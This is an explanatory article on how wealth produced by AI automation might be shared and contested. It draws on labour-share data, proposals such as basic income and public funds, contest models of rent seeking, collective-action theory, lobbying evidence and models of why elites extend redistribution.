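# Rent seeking over AI wealth and the bargaining power of displaced people

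## What is being divided, and how a payment can be captured

Most households live on wages. If artificial intelligence (AI) came to do nearly all paid work, that income would shrink, and the people who lost it would depend on money or shares that a government, a public fund, or the companies that own the machines agreed to give them. Economists, politicians and AI companies have proposed many such schemes. All of them involve very large sums, which attract people who would like to redirect them. How well a scheme holds up depends partly on its design and partly on its recipients' bargaining power, meaning what they could still withhold or threaten if the money stopped.

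### The labour share

An economy's income goes partly to people for their work and partly to people for what they own, such as company shares, land, buildings and patents. The labour share is the part paid for work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) defines it as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. By that measure, it was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest level since the series began in 1947.

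Suppose a country of a hundred people produces 100 a year. Everyone works for the same pay, and ten of the hundred also own all the capital. With a labour share of 60%, each person earns 0.6 in wages and each owner collects a further 4 from capital. Then machines take over most of the work, output stays at 100, and the labour share falls to 10%. Wages drop to 0.1 a head, and the ten owners collect the other 90, or 9 each. Bringing the ninety non-owners back to 0.6 would mean moving 45 a year to them from the owners, half of all capital income. Growth would soften this. In an economy six times as large, a 10% labour share would again pay out 60 in wages, while the owners would collect 540 from capital.

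Real ownership is less unequal than that, though perhaps not by much for AI. The Gini scale measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey of policies for an automated economy, cites US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

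In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, whether the labour share falls to 10% or lower depends on whether people remain necessary somewhere in production. Output is $Y = F(K, G(H, AI))$, where $K$ is physical capital, including robots and computer chips, and $G$ is cognitive work, which humans ($H$) or AI can supply. Production needs both capital and cognitive work, since a robot without instructions produces nothing. If AI is only a tool, or can do some essential tasks but not all, then output is limited by the tasks that only humans can do. Human work stays scarce, employers keep paying for it, and the labour share settles above zero. If AI can do every essential task, human work becomes a vanishing part of the total and the labour share tends to 0.

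In that case, the share going to AI software also tends to 0. Software can be copied almost for free, so it fills whatever hardware exists and stops being scarce. Chips and robots then limit growth, and the share of physical capital tends to 1. These are long-run limits, and AI software might take a very large share for a while before then.

As of December 2026, the economy is still a long way from any of this. The labour share fell again in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026) series. But it has been falling for decades, and the news site GDN Online named weaker unions and globalisation among the causes.

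The clearer sign is in hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The study found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 2005–2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment had dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap came from people whom employers never hired. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may explain part of it. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the baseline. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extended the faster growth of 2015–2019 and got a shortfall about twice as large.

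Most people still have their jobs and whatever bargaining power comes with them. The losses seem to fall on people trying to get hired, who can't strike because they have no job.

### Rent, rent seeking and four ways to fail

Some of the 90 in the example is harder to share out because it pays for replacing worn-out machines and for persuading people to invest in new ones. A state that took that part would soon have fewer machines. It is safer to share out the AI surplus, which is the extra income that AI produces beyond what is needed to pay for the labour and capital used.

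At the level of a single resource or firm, economists call this kind of income rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. If a company sells an AI service for 100, and chips, electricity, staff and an acceptable return to investors cost 75, the remaining 25 is rent. A tax could take much of that 25 without giving the company a reason to close the service. The company, its suppliers, rival firms and politicians all have reason to want it. Rent seeking is spending effort or money to win a larger share of existing wealth through politics, without producing more. A firm that pays lobbyists to win a tax exemption is rent seeking, and so is an industry that campaigns to have a public fund buy its shares.

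Suppose a state does collect the money and promises every adult a monthly payment. One danger is *capture*, where money or control meant for the public ends up with a better organised group. This can happen before any payment goes out, for instance if fund managers steer investments to their friends or contractors who run the payment system charge whatever they like.

*Conditioning* means making a payment depend on what recipients do, who they are or what they buy. Some conditions have good motives, such as a rule that parents send their children to school. But when an economy has little work to offer, people can fail a work requirement through no fault of their own, and an official then decides who has tried hard enough.

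*Politicization*, the use of a payment to win votes or punish opponents, is closely related. It does not need formal conditions. A governing party may raise the payment just before an election or imply that certain districts will wait longer for theirs.

*Erosion* quietly shrinks the payment through inflation, budget cuts or raids on its fund, without anyone abolishing it. A payment frozen at 1,000 a month while prices rise by 3% a year loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years, and no legislator has to vote for the loss. Fast growth can erode a payment in a second way. If output grew by 10% a year, a payment that kept up with prices but not with output would fall to about two fifths of its original share of the economy in ten years. Recipients would be no poorer than before, but nearly all the new wealth would have gone elsewhere.

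### What people can withhold

Leverage is whatever a group can withhold or threaten to get a share. The plainest form is work. Strikers stop production, and the employer loses money until somebody settles. Taxes are a slower form of leverage. A government that relies on taxing wages and what wage earners buy needs its people to earn and spend, and that need weakens as the tax base shifts to a handful of AI and chip companies. Military service is also a kind of work. A state that needs millions of soldiers has to keep millions of families on its side, but it may not have to if it has enough drones.

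People without jobs can still vote, block roads or riot. But their right to vote may depend indirectly on work, as Trammell and Ho (2026) explain in *Controlling the capital after AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which they take to include robots able to do physical work.) A common view is that democracy spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because cities and literacy let large groups of workers strike if elites refused them representation. If so, the right to vote would be less secure once people lost the power to strike, though Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, given how much rich countries already pay to people who do not work.

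One response is to preserve the leverage that people get from work. Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, argues that governments should put full employment ahead of cash payments and spend revenue from AI-driven productivity on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Irwin and Brown quote him as saying, "Tighter job markets give workers options." His point about bargaining power is fair, since a strike by carers would hurt. But the state would first have to collect the AI revenue and then agree to spend it on these jobs, so the workers would also depend on a political decision.

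The other response is to give people a new form of leverage, through ownership.

### Ways of sharing, from gifts to ownership

Five proposals come up often. Under a universal basic income (UBI), the government pays everyone regular cash, without conditions. Universal basic services (UBS) are free public services that cover basic needs, possibly including food and housing. A sovereign wealth fund (SWF) is a state-owned investment fund, which may pay a dividend to citizens. Universal basic capital (UBC) gives each person income-earning assets of their own, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies. Company philanthropy depends on owners choosing to give, so it requires no law.

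Trammell and Ho argue that most of these differ mainly in how much control citizens get over the capital that earns the income. They add an extreme case in which each citizen owns some valuable equipment and holds a device that can redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. The table lists them from least control to most.

| Scheme | Who owns the capital | What citizens can do if the money stops |
|---|---|---|
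| Philanthropy | Private owners | Appeal to the givers |
| UBI | Private owners | Vote for a government that will tax and regulate the owners |
| SWF | The state | Vote for a government that will use the fund's power as a shareholder |
| UBC | Each citizen | Vote their own shares and collect dividends directly |
| UBC with kill switches | Each citizen | Switch off the equipment |

A fund or a personal shareholding has a practical advantage over a tax, because the dividends keep arriving even if the company moves to another country. The kill switch is meant to illustrate a principle, and Trammell and Ho say a careless version would carry immense risks. But it shows what the scale measures, since a citizen who switches off a machine is doing roughly what a striker does.

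UBS has no place on their scale. A citizen who receives free housing has a vote over the capital, just as one who receives cash does. But with housing the state chooses the house, which gives it more room to attach conditions. The categories can also overlap. Alaska's fund pays a dividend, while Norway's is closer to UBS because it pays for public services.

The order is also less fixed than a table suggests. A democratically run fund that uses its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than millions of small, scattered shareholdings would. But a fund could just as easily give them less say if its managers answer to whichever party won the last election.

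Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might hand out capital instead of paying people cash and letting those who want capital buy it. People who have always lived on wages may save too little or invest badly. Concentrated ownership may give the richest undue political influence, which harms everyone else. A large fund can also invest more cheaply than a small saver, and in private companies that are closed to small savers.

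### How much of the income a tax could still collect

A scheme also needs a source of money that survives automation. Growiec and colleagues use the model described above to test the main candidates. Their main idea is that a levy keeps working only if it falls on something that stays scarce, which in their model's long run is physical capital.

UBC passes this test. It spreads ownership itself, and its payouts grow with the capital stock without anyone adjusting them. The holdings must not be transferable, though, or ownership would concentrate again. A UBI funded by a capital tax can produce the same after-tax distribution of income if the law ties the payment to capital income. Selling permits to build robots and data centres and paying out the revenue has much the same effect, and companies would find it harder to dodge because they pay before they build. Taxes on land and energy are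 less certain to help, and taxes on consumption help mostly during the transition.

The token tax, a charge on the use of AI models based on how much text or other data they process, fares worst of the taxes. In the short run it could reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because AI ownership is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital. Later, software's share of income shrinks, and so does the tax base.

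Growiec and colleagues make only one remark about politics, which they label speculative. They say that under a capital tax the owners still hold the capital, so they have reason to hide it, move it abroad, and lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than their own income. This is erosion through rent seeking, and it is the main difference between two policies that look nearly identical in the equations.

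In the economy simulated in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), the scarce asset is the trained model and its brand. Anyone can rent similar chips, so competition drives down the return on hardware, and the lasting rent goes to the model's owner. Wossnig assumes this rent is about an eighth of total output and regards that as conservative. If the owner lives in the same country, progressive and wealth taxes can spread the gains. If the owner lives abroad, the rent leaves as a licence fee, and corporate, robot and token taxes largely miss it. Only taxes at source collect it, such as a tax on AI revenue earned in the country or a withholding tax on the licence fee. Treaties commonly cap such withholding taxes well below the 30% rate used in the simulation.

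These two models differ on whether chips or trained models will be scarce. That probably depends on whether a few companies keep control of the market, and Wossnig accepts that competition could erode the rent. Neither model gives much support for a token tax as a permanent source of revenue. Displaced workers also have less bargaining power in the importing country, because a worker in Britain has no vote in the country where the owners live.

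Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI must become, on tasks that machines can already do, before the public's share of AI rents covers a transfer of 11% of US GDP, or about $12,000 a year for each adult. "AI rents" here means all the capital income that AI earns, a broader sense than the one above. If the public collects 14.5% of these rents, a figure based on what US companies actually pay in federal corporate tax, AI must reach about 5.6 times today's automation productivity. If it collects 33%, the requirement drops to about 3.2 times. For a transfer of 5% of GDP, the requirements are 3.3 and 1.9 times, respectively.

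The requirement is proportional to $(B/\Theta)^{0.66}$, where $B$ is the transfer as a share of GDP and $\Theta$ the share of rents that the public collects. Raising $\Theta$ therefore lowers the requirement most when $\Theta$ is small, and full public ownership would lower it only from 3.2, its level at 33% collection, to about 1.6. The formula also gives a rough estimate of the effect of capture, which Nayebi does not model. If organised groups took a quarter of the money before it reached citizens, the state would have to raise a third more to deliver the same 11% of GDP, and the requirement at 33% collection would rise from 3.2 to about 3.9.

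Nayebi's numbers are a stress test and have no dates attached. Nayebi assumes that running AI uses up 60% of its gross income. That share is very uncertain, and other plausible values move the 5.6 anywhere from 4.8 to 7.6. A market with few AI companies makes the transfer easier to fund, because monopoly profits add to the pool that a government could tax, but Nayebi warns that it also leaves governments dependent on a few suppliers. Those suppliers would have the most to gain from lobbying to keep the profits, and the most money to do it with.

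The evidence on how such schemes hold up includes formal models of contests over rent and of why the powerful share at all, cross-country studies of states that need little from their people, and experiments on how transfers affect votes. It also includes the records of benefit programmes, the histories of public funds and of shares given to citizens, and the proposals now under debate, including a bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders and an offer from OpenAI.

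## Contest models of rent seeking

In the 1950s and 1960s, economists who tried to measure the harm from monopolies and tariffs kept getting tiny numbers. Arnold Harberger put the cost of monopoly in the United States at about 0.1% of gross national product, according to Econlib's biography *Gordon Tullock*. He counted only the deadweight loss, which is the value lost when a high price stops people from buying things they would otherwise have bought. He left out the extra money that the remaining customers paid, because the monopolist gained what they lost.

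Tullock (1967), in *The Welfare Costs of Monopolies, Tariffs, and Theft*, complained that such results were persuading younger economists that tariffs and monopolies hardly mattered. He answered that people compete to get a monopoly or a tariff, and the competition uses up time and money. Theft likewise only moves wealth from one person to another, but the hours thieves spend on it and the locks householders buy are a real loss.

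Seven years later, Anne Krueger named the behaviour in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), which looked at countries where importers needed a government licence. If the state issued licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms built capacity they didn't need. If every wholesaler who applied got a share, too many small wholesalers entered the trade. If officials decided case by case, firms moved to the capital, hired officials' relatives or paid bribes. In Krueger's account, bribes waste resources as well as transferring money, because the prospect of receiving them leads people to spend years on degrees and job hunting to get a government post.

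Krueger estimated that rents of all kinds came to 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and that import licences alone were worth about 15% of Turkey's GNP in 1968. These figures measure the value of the rents. As the economist David Henderson points out, Krueger did not estimate how much of that value people used up competing for them. Still, a state that collected a large part of the AI surplus and let officials decide who deserved it would resemble the case-by-case licence system, with larger rents to compete for.

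### Tullock's contest

In 1980 Tullock proposed a simple model of the chase. Several players want a prize worth $V$. Each spends some amount $x_i$, and nobody gets their money back. If everyone together spends $X$, player $i$ wins with probability

$$p_i = \frac{x_i}{X}$$

It is a raffle in which each dollar buys one ticket.

How much should a player buy? Call the rivals' total spending $R$. A player who spends $x$ expects to gain $V\frac{x}{x+R} - x$. One more dollar raises the chance of winning by $R/(x+R)^2$, so it pays to keep spending until $V R/(x+R)^2 = 1$. If $n$ identical players all reason this way, they all spend the same $x$, so $R = (n-1)x$ and the total is $nx$. Putting these into the condition gives

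$$x = \frac{n-1}{n^2}V, \qquad nx = \frac{n-1}{n}V$$

With a prize of 100 and two players, each spends 25 and the total is 50. With ten players, each spends 9, but the total is 90. Each of the ten wins 10 on average, for an expected net gain of 1.

The rate of rent dissipation is the share of the prize that the players use up in fighting for it. Here it is 50% for two players and 90% for ten. The rate also depends on how strongly spending determines who wins. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, note that if the highest spender always wins, the players use up the whole prize on average, even if there are only two of them. The players waste less if each further unit of effort costs more than the last. When effort $x$ costs $x^\gamma$, *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the rate as $\frac{1}{\gamma}\frac{n-1}{n}$, so with $\gamma = 2$ the players would waste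 no more than half the prize, however many there are.

A fight over an AI levy would also run for several rounds, through committees, legislative chambers and courts. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected spending in such contests is always below the value of the prize. Discouragement is one force that lowers spending, since a side that has fallen behind has less reason to continue.

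Discouragement matters even in a single round if the players are unequal. Suppose two sides want a prize of 100, and a unit of effort costs the first side 1 and the second side 4. The first might have lobbyists and lawyers on staff, while the second has to start from nothing. If their efforts are $a$ and $b$, the first side stops adding effort when $100b/(a+b)^2 = 1$ and the second when $100a/(a+b)^2 = 4$. These conditions give $a = 4b$, and so $a = 16$ and $b = 4$. The low-cost side wins 80% of the time. Each side spends 16, since the second side buys 4 units at 4 each, so total spending is 32, down from 50 when the two were equal.

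More generally, if the second side's unit cost is $c$ times the first's, the first side wins with probability $c/(1+c)$ and each side pays $100c/(1+c)^2$.

| Cost disadvantage of the weaker side | Stronger side wins | Total spending on a prize of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 |
| 4 times | 80% | 32 |
| 9 times | 90% | 18 |
| 99 times | 99% | 2 |

So a contest with little spending can still be very unfair. If AI companies and the people who lost their jobs spent almost nothing fighting over a tax, they might have reached a settlement both could accept, or one side might have had no hope of winning. Cheaper tools don't necessarily make the contest fairer. If AI cut the cost of letters, legal research and campaign material by the same proportion for both sides, the odds in this model would not change, because only the ratio of costs matters.

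### One firm against a thousand people

The players above are single decision makers. People who live on a public payment would be a large group, which creates an additional problem. Suppose one firm will gain 100 if a measure passes, and a thousand people will each gain 0.1 if it fails, so both sides have the same total at stake. Effort costs everyone 1 per unit.

Let the firm's effort be $F$ and the crowd's combined effort be $C$. The firm spends until $100C/(F+C)^2 = 1$. Each member of the crowd weighs a unit of effort only against their own gain, so the crowd stops at $0.1F/(F+C)^2 = 1$. Therefore $F = 1000C$, and the firm wins 99.9% of the time. Total spending is about 0.1, a thousandth of the prize. If the thousand people could act as one, they would win half the time.

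Recruiting more people doesn't improve a group's odds in this model. Hillman and Ursprung show that the odds depend on what one member of each group has at stake, not on how many members there are. A million people with 0.1 each at stake would do no better than a thousand with the same individual stake, since each would still rather leave the effort to someone else.

The economist Vilfredo Pareto had described almost this case decades earlier, with a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person. Mancur Olson turned the idea into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." A member of a larger group has less effect on the outcome and, if the group must divide what it wins, also gets a smaller share.

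Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, accept that each person does less in a larger group but dispute that the group as a whole must. Their argument depends on how quickly effort gets more expensive. They measure this by the elasticity of marginal cost, $\alpha$, which is the percentage by which the cost of the next unit rises when a person's effort rises by 1%. In the example above $\alpha$ is 0. If the stakes are the same but everyone's costs are curved, the condition for each side gives the firm odds of

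$$1000^{\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}} \text{ to } 1$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the firm's chance of winning falls from 99.9% to about 91%. It falls to 50% with $\alpha = 1$, where doubling your effort quadruples its total cost, and to 9% with $\alpha = 2$. A thousand people who each put in a little effort have a low marginal cost, while the firm, which Esteban and Ray would treat as a group of one, has a high marginal cost because it has to supply all its effort itself.

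Esteban and Ray think the realistic value of $\alpha$ depends on whether people contribute time or money. Time is limited, so each extra hour is harder to give up than the last, and poorer people find it harder to borrow. Rich groups can give money, and the burden of giving more rises more slowly for them. Esteban and Ray conclude that large groups should do well in conflicts among people with low incomes, such as those over welfare, and that narrow lobbies should do well on tariffs and tax cuts.

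That result is less comforting for displaced workers than it first appears. Esteban and Ray give everyone the same cost curve, but the fight over the AI surplus would set people who can offer time against companies that can offer money. Esteban and Ray also assume that the marginal cost of effort starts at zero, so everyone contributes something. If people must first spend an evening working out what a bill on AI licence fees does, many with a small stake will not start. But people without jobs have more free hours, so they may find it easier to give one up.

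Organisation can make up part of the difference. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, study a group that gets what it wants only if enough members act, where each member privately knows how burdensome acting would be for them. Without organisation, a large group can succeed only if the number of people needed grows more slowly than $n^{2/3}$, where $n$ is the size of the group. For example, if the group becomes a thousand times larger, the number needed may become at most about a hundred times larger. If the number grows faster than that, an unorganised group above a certain size has no chance of success.

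A simple organisation does better. It asks who would be willing to act and, if enough people volunteer, randomly picks exactly the number needed. If too few volunteer, it calls off the action so that nobody wastes any effort. Each person picked knows that the action will fail without them, so they take part. Battaglini and Palfrey find that this works well for groups of thousands, but that for a nation of tens of millions it is no better than having no organisation. They conclude that groups of that size need an institution with the power to compel people, such as a government. This is a problem for people who depend on a state payment, because the institution that could organise them is the one they would be bargaining with.

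### Why an equal payment is harder to fight over

James Buchanan and Roger Congleton argued in *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998) for a generality principle, that government programmes should treat everyone alike, as a good law does. An equal cash payment to every adult satisfies this principle, but a fund that a legislature can divide as it likes does not.

A rule requiring equal shares removes the incentive to fight over how money is divided. If three voters must divide 90 by majority vote, any two can take 45 each and leave the third with nothing. The excluded voter can then offer one of the others 50 to switch sides, and the bargaining can continue this way without end. If the rules require equal shares, each voter gets 30 and no coalition can gain by forming. Similarly, in the contest model, ten regions competing for a divisible fund of 100 would together spend 90 on the fight.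 If every resident of every region must get the same amount, lobbying can't change the division, so the regions have no reason to spend the 90.

But the people who pay for the fund would still want it to be smaller. Equal shares don't remove that conflict, and they make each recipient's stake small and identical, as it is for the thousand people facing one firm. Hillman and Ursprung show that what two groups will spend in such a contest is at most the value of the benefit to the average member. The generality principle therefore protects a payment well against capture by favoured recipients and against politicians who want to reward particular districts, but much less well against gradual cuts.

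The wording of the law might help displaced people defend a payment. Esteban and Ray call a benefit "public" to a group if one member's gain doesn't shrink as others join. A 10% tariff is public to an industry, while an extra $1 billion for a health programme is private, because more patients means less for each. A payment set at a fixed amount per person is public in the same way. A payment that divides a fixed pot is private, and it gives recipients a reason to want other people removed. Esteban and Ray's model suggests that a large group can defend the fixed amount per person more easily, although somebody has to cover the cost if the population grows. They also observe that poor people rarely lobby to exclude those just above them, and that most campaigns appeal to some broad category, so recipients may be less inclined to exclude others in practice than in theory.

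Gary Becker was more optimistic about pressure groups. He argued in 1983 that competition among them limits waste. A tax usually costs people more than the money it raises, because it also discourages some useful activity. Taxpayers therefore lose more than a dollar for every dollar that recipients get, and the more wasteful the transfer, the more reason they have to resist it. The transfers that survive should be those with little deadweight loss. By this logic, a levy on AI rents ought to do well politically, since a tax on pure rent discourages very little.

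Hillman and Ursprung point out that Becker reached this result by leaving out the cost of lobbying. They also cite Toke Aidt, who showed in 2003 that the argument needs every group to be organised and active. Taxpayers are often neither, and Aidt found that they have most reason to stay passive when a policy is most wasteful. With the AI surplus, a few companies would pay and millions of people would receive, so the payers would instead be the organised side. They might defeat a levy that had hardly any deadweight loss.

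### What people do in laboratory contests

Researchers can't easily see how much effort real rivals put into a political fight, so many have run Tullock's contest in a laboratory. In 1989 Edward Millner and Michael Pratt had pairs of people compete for $8. The model predicts that each person will spend $2, but the participants spent significantly more.

Participants in contest experiments usually spend more than the model predicts. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies and found significant overspending in 28 of them. The median was 72% above the prediction. At that rate, two players would together spend 86% of the prize's value instead of the predicted 50%, and four players would together spend more than the prize is worth. In several of the studies, participants lost money on average.

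Overspending also grows with the number of rivals. In one experiment that Sheremeta describes, it was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. His first main explanation is that people make mistakes, and a larger budget allows larger ones. When he offered groups of four a prize of 120, for which the model predicts bids of 22.5 each, participants with 60 to spend bid 29.3 on average and those with 40 bid 21.0, though he adds that people with more money may simply feel freer to spend it. His second is that many people like winning. When he offered a prize of zero, more than 40% of participants still paid to compete for it.

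These experiments are weak evidence that lobbying over AI wealth will cost more than the wealth is worth. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2023) reexamined the same 30 studies and found that people overspend more in contests they play once than in contests they repeat. Professional lobbyists have a lot of practice, so they may overspend less than the participants did. The data are also limited to 39 unweighted observations from five Western countries.

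Laboratory experiments give better support to the model's predictions about direction. In a later short review, Sheremeta reports that most of these predictions hold, including the one that weaker players get discouraged. Experiments support Olson's theory less well. The experiments in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* involved groups of up to 100 people, and the large groups provided a shared benefit much as small ones did, even though each person's contribution made almost no difference. However, these groups of volunteers were far smaller than a group of ten million strangers.

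### High returns and very little money

In a lopsided contest, the winner should gain a lot while spending little, and some studies of lobbying have found this. In 2004 the American Jobs Creation Act let multinational companies bring foreign profits back to the United States at a tax rate of just over 5% instead of 35%. A study by Raquel Alexander and Susan Scholz, reported by the radio station WHQR (2012), found that the companies saved $220 for every dollar they had spent lobbying for the law.

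That figure is an average for one very lucrative law. We can't infer from it what one more dollar would have bought, or whether Congress would have passed the law anyway. It also excludes the money other companies spent on bills that failed.

The first Trump administration's tariffs on Chinese goods are a better test, because companies applied for exemptions and researchers could compare approved and rejected applicants. Officials approved only 14.6% of the applications in the sample, the researchers wrote in ProMarket, an economics publication. Companies that had given money to Republicans, who held the White House, were more likely to get an exemption, and companies that had given to Democrats were less likely. In an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the researchers estimated that an approval raised the median firm's market value by $51 million, and that all approved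 exemptions together added $57 billion. For comparison, US companies spent a little over $3 billion on lobbying of every kind in 2016, according to figures that Lehigh University quotes. Politically connected companies may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, though they did a lot of work to rule that out.

Investors also seem to believe that the policies companies lobby for are valuable. *The Returns to Lobbying on Trade Policy* (2025) examined companies that had lobbied for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the United States abandoned after the 2016 election. Their shares underperformed by 1.68% after the unexpected election result. This shows that the agreement was worth something to them, but not that their lobbying helped produce it.

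Tullock asked in 1972 why companies don't spend far more when the returns are this high, and it has been a puzzle ever since. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) compares political donations with the value of the policies at stake. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. Sugar producers gave $192,000 in 1985 and kept a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. Yet 40% of the Fortune 500 companies had no political action committee, the legal means of making such donations, and only 4% of the committees' contributions were close to the legal limit.

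"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" argues that donations mostly don't buy policy. It reviews nearly 40 studies of whether contributions change how members of Congress vote, in which about three out of four tests found no significant effect or one in the wrong direction. In the paper's own analysis of House votes on business issues from 1978 to 1994, the effect disappeared once each legislator was compared with the same legislator at other times. The paper treats giving as something people do because they enjoy politics, like giving to charity. Most of the money in 2000 came from some 21 million individuals, who gave about $115 each.

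The contest model offers a different explanation for low spending, at least in cases like sugar. The subsidy transferred about $1.1 billion a year from consumers to the industry, or roughly $4 for each American. Nobody organises a campaign over $4, so the industry faced little opposition and had little reason to spend. In the example of the firm and the thousand people, total spending was a thousandth of the prize. Ansolabehere and colleagues would answer that such high returns should draw in other industries until the returns fell to normal. The model doesn't account for this, because it takes the number of contestants as given.

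Hillman and Ursprung add Tullock's own explanation, that voters punish politicians who hand out money openly. A city that wants to reward its bus drivers may run half-empty buses, because that creates jobs for drivers without a visible pay rise. This hidden transfer is wasteful and delivers a smaller rent, so there is less to compete for. They expect more rent seeking in autocracies, where rulers can give money directly to whomever they like.

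These studies partly disagree because they look at different decisions. The evidence against influence concerns donations and recorded votes in Congress, where members have to answer to voters and a party. The tariff study concerns thousands of small decisions that officials made out of most voters' sight. Money probably matters more for decisions of that kind, and an AI payment scheme would involve many of them, such as which company runs the payment system, which firms get relief from the levy and who counts as eligible. The work of Ansolabehere and colleagues also came long before AI companies put money into the 2026 elections.

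### What the models leave out

Tullock's contest model assumes that anyone can spend as much as the prize justifies. People with no income can't, however much is at stake, and have to spend time instead. The model also assumes that winning one contest gives no advantage in the next. But if AI owners won a lower tax this year, they would have more money to spend on next year's contest.

Effort in the model burdens only the person who makes it, so the model cannot represent a strike, which works by harming others and which displaced workers could no longer threaten. It also leaves out votes, except as something effort might win. It treats the state only as a lottery that picks the winner, whereas real politicians write the rules and may prefer a scheme that keeps everyone coming back to them for favours.

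Finally, in these models the prize already exists when the contest begins, someone always wins it, and nobody can offer a rival a share in return for staying out. In practice, those who already control the wealth might well make such an offer if a contest would be expensive enough, and the other side would then have to decide whether to believe it.

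## Models of why the powerful share

An offer to share wealth does little to prevent a damaging fight if the other side doesn't expect the sharing to last. People don't believe a promise that the promiser will later gain by breaking, which is known as the commitment problem. For example, owners of AI might promise everyone a generous income while workers can still strike, and then have much less reason to keep paying once machines have replaced those workers.

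### Why a promise of money may not be enough

The best-known model of this problem explains why the rich extended the vote. During the nineteenth century, the rich in several European countries gave poorer men the right to vote, and the new voters went on to tax them. In Britain, taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich shared the vote because they feared revolution and couldn't prevent it with money alone.

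Revolution is a threat only occasionally, for example in a slump or after a lost war. The elite can calm unrest by paying the poor, but everyone knows that the payments will stop when the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes a promise of continued payments believable, because a poor majority can then set taxes in quiet years too.

The model reduces to a short condition. Suppose a poor person earns $y$ a year and receives an extra $t$ only in years when revolt threatens. The chance of such a year is $q$, and people value each year at $b$ times the year before. When a threat comes, accepting the elite's money is worth, on average,

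$$y + t\,[(1-b) + bq]$$

a year. The weight $1-b$ belongs to the present year, when the transfer is certain. The weight $b$ belongs to all later years together, when the transfer arrives only with probability $q$. Revolt gives each poor person $(1-m)R$ a year instead, where $R$ is what each would get from dividing up the whole economy's income and $m$ is the share that the fighting destroys.

Take $y=1$, $t=1$, $b=0.9$ and $R=3$.

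| Share destroyed ($m$) | Chance of a threat each year ($q$) | Value of accepting transfers | Value of revolt | What the elite must concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.5 | Transfers in dangerous years |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.28 | 1.5 | A lasting institution |
| 0.8 | Any | At least 1, even with no transfer | 0.6 | Nothing |

In the second row, a yearly transfer would be worth 2 in total, more than revolt. The elite can therefore still avoid a revolt by handing over the power to set the transfer. The point at which they switch between offering money and giving up this power is a $q$ of about 0.44.

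In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people who threaten revolt more often are less likely to get the vote, because a frequent threat makes the elite's promise of future payments believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state under a parliament that couldn't appoint ministers, while Britain and France, where unions mattered little, extended the vote.

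The cut-off is less sharp than the table suggests. Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the proposition that contains it, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction. The example shows one problem with the cut-off. If poor people in the second row expected to get the vote at the next threat, a single payment now would make waiting worth about 1.74 a year, more than revolt would give them. The elite could therefore pay once more and delay reform, so the vote might come only after several threats.

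In *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a model of how capitalism survives its crises, the elite redistribute exactly enough to prevent revolt. They can make their promise to keep redistributing credible through the vote, but also through social rights in a constitution or automatic stabilisers, which are taxes and benefits that adjust in a slump without a new law. With any of these, recipients don't have to win the payment again every year.

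### Bargaining before the leverage goes

Suppose the police and army automate, so that a revolt would destroy 80% of the economy instead of 50%. People who had won only transfers would lose them, because the elite would no longer need to pay. People who had already won a lasting institution would keep their extra 1 a year. This is the case for bargaining early, while the threat of revolt can still win concessions. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, applies this argument to legislation and recommends that governments pass the tax before they get most of their revenue from AI capital and lose their incentive to look after citizens.

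But losing work doesn't by itself remove the threat of revolt, because people with less to lose and more to win are harder to ignore. In the condition above, the elite can ignore the poor only if $(1-m)R$ is less than $y$. If the poor have an income of 1 and the prize is 3, fighting must destroy more than two thirds of the economy for this to hold. If automation cut their income to 0.2 and raised the prize to 6, fighting would have to destroy about 97%. The early-bargaining argument therefore depends mostly on automated force, and less on unemployment.

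It also depends on the institution being permanent, which Acemoglu and Robinson assume. They acknowledge that coups happen, but think that excluding people from politics is hard once parties have formed. An ordinary law that creates a monthly payment is much easier to undo, since a later legislature can repeal it.

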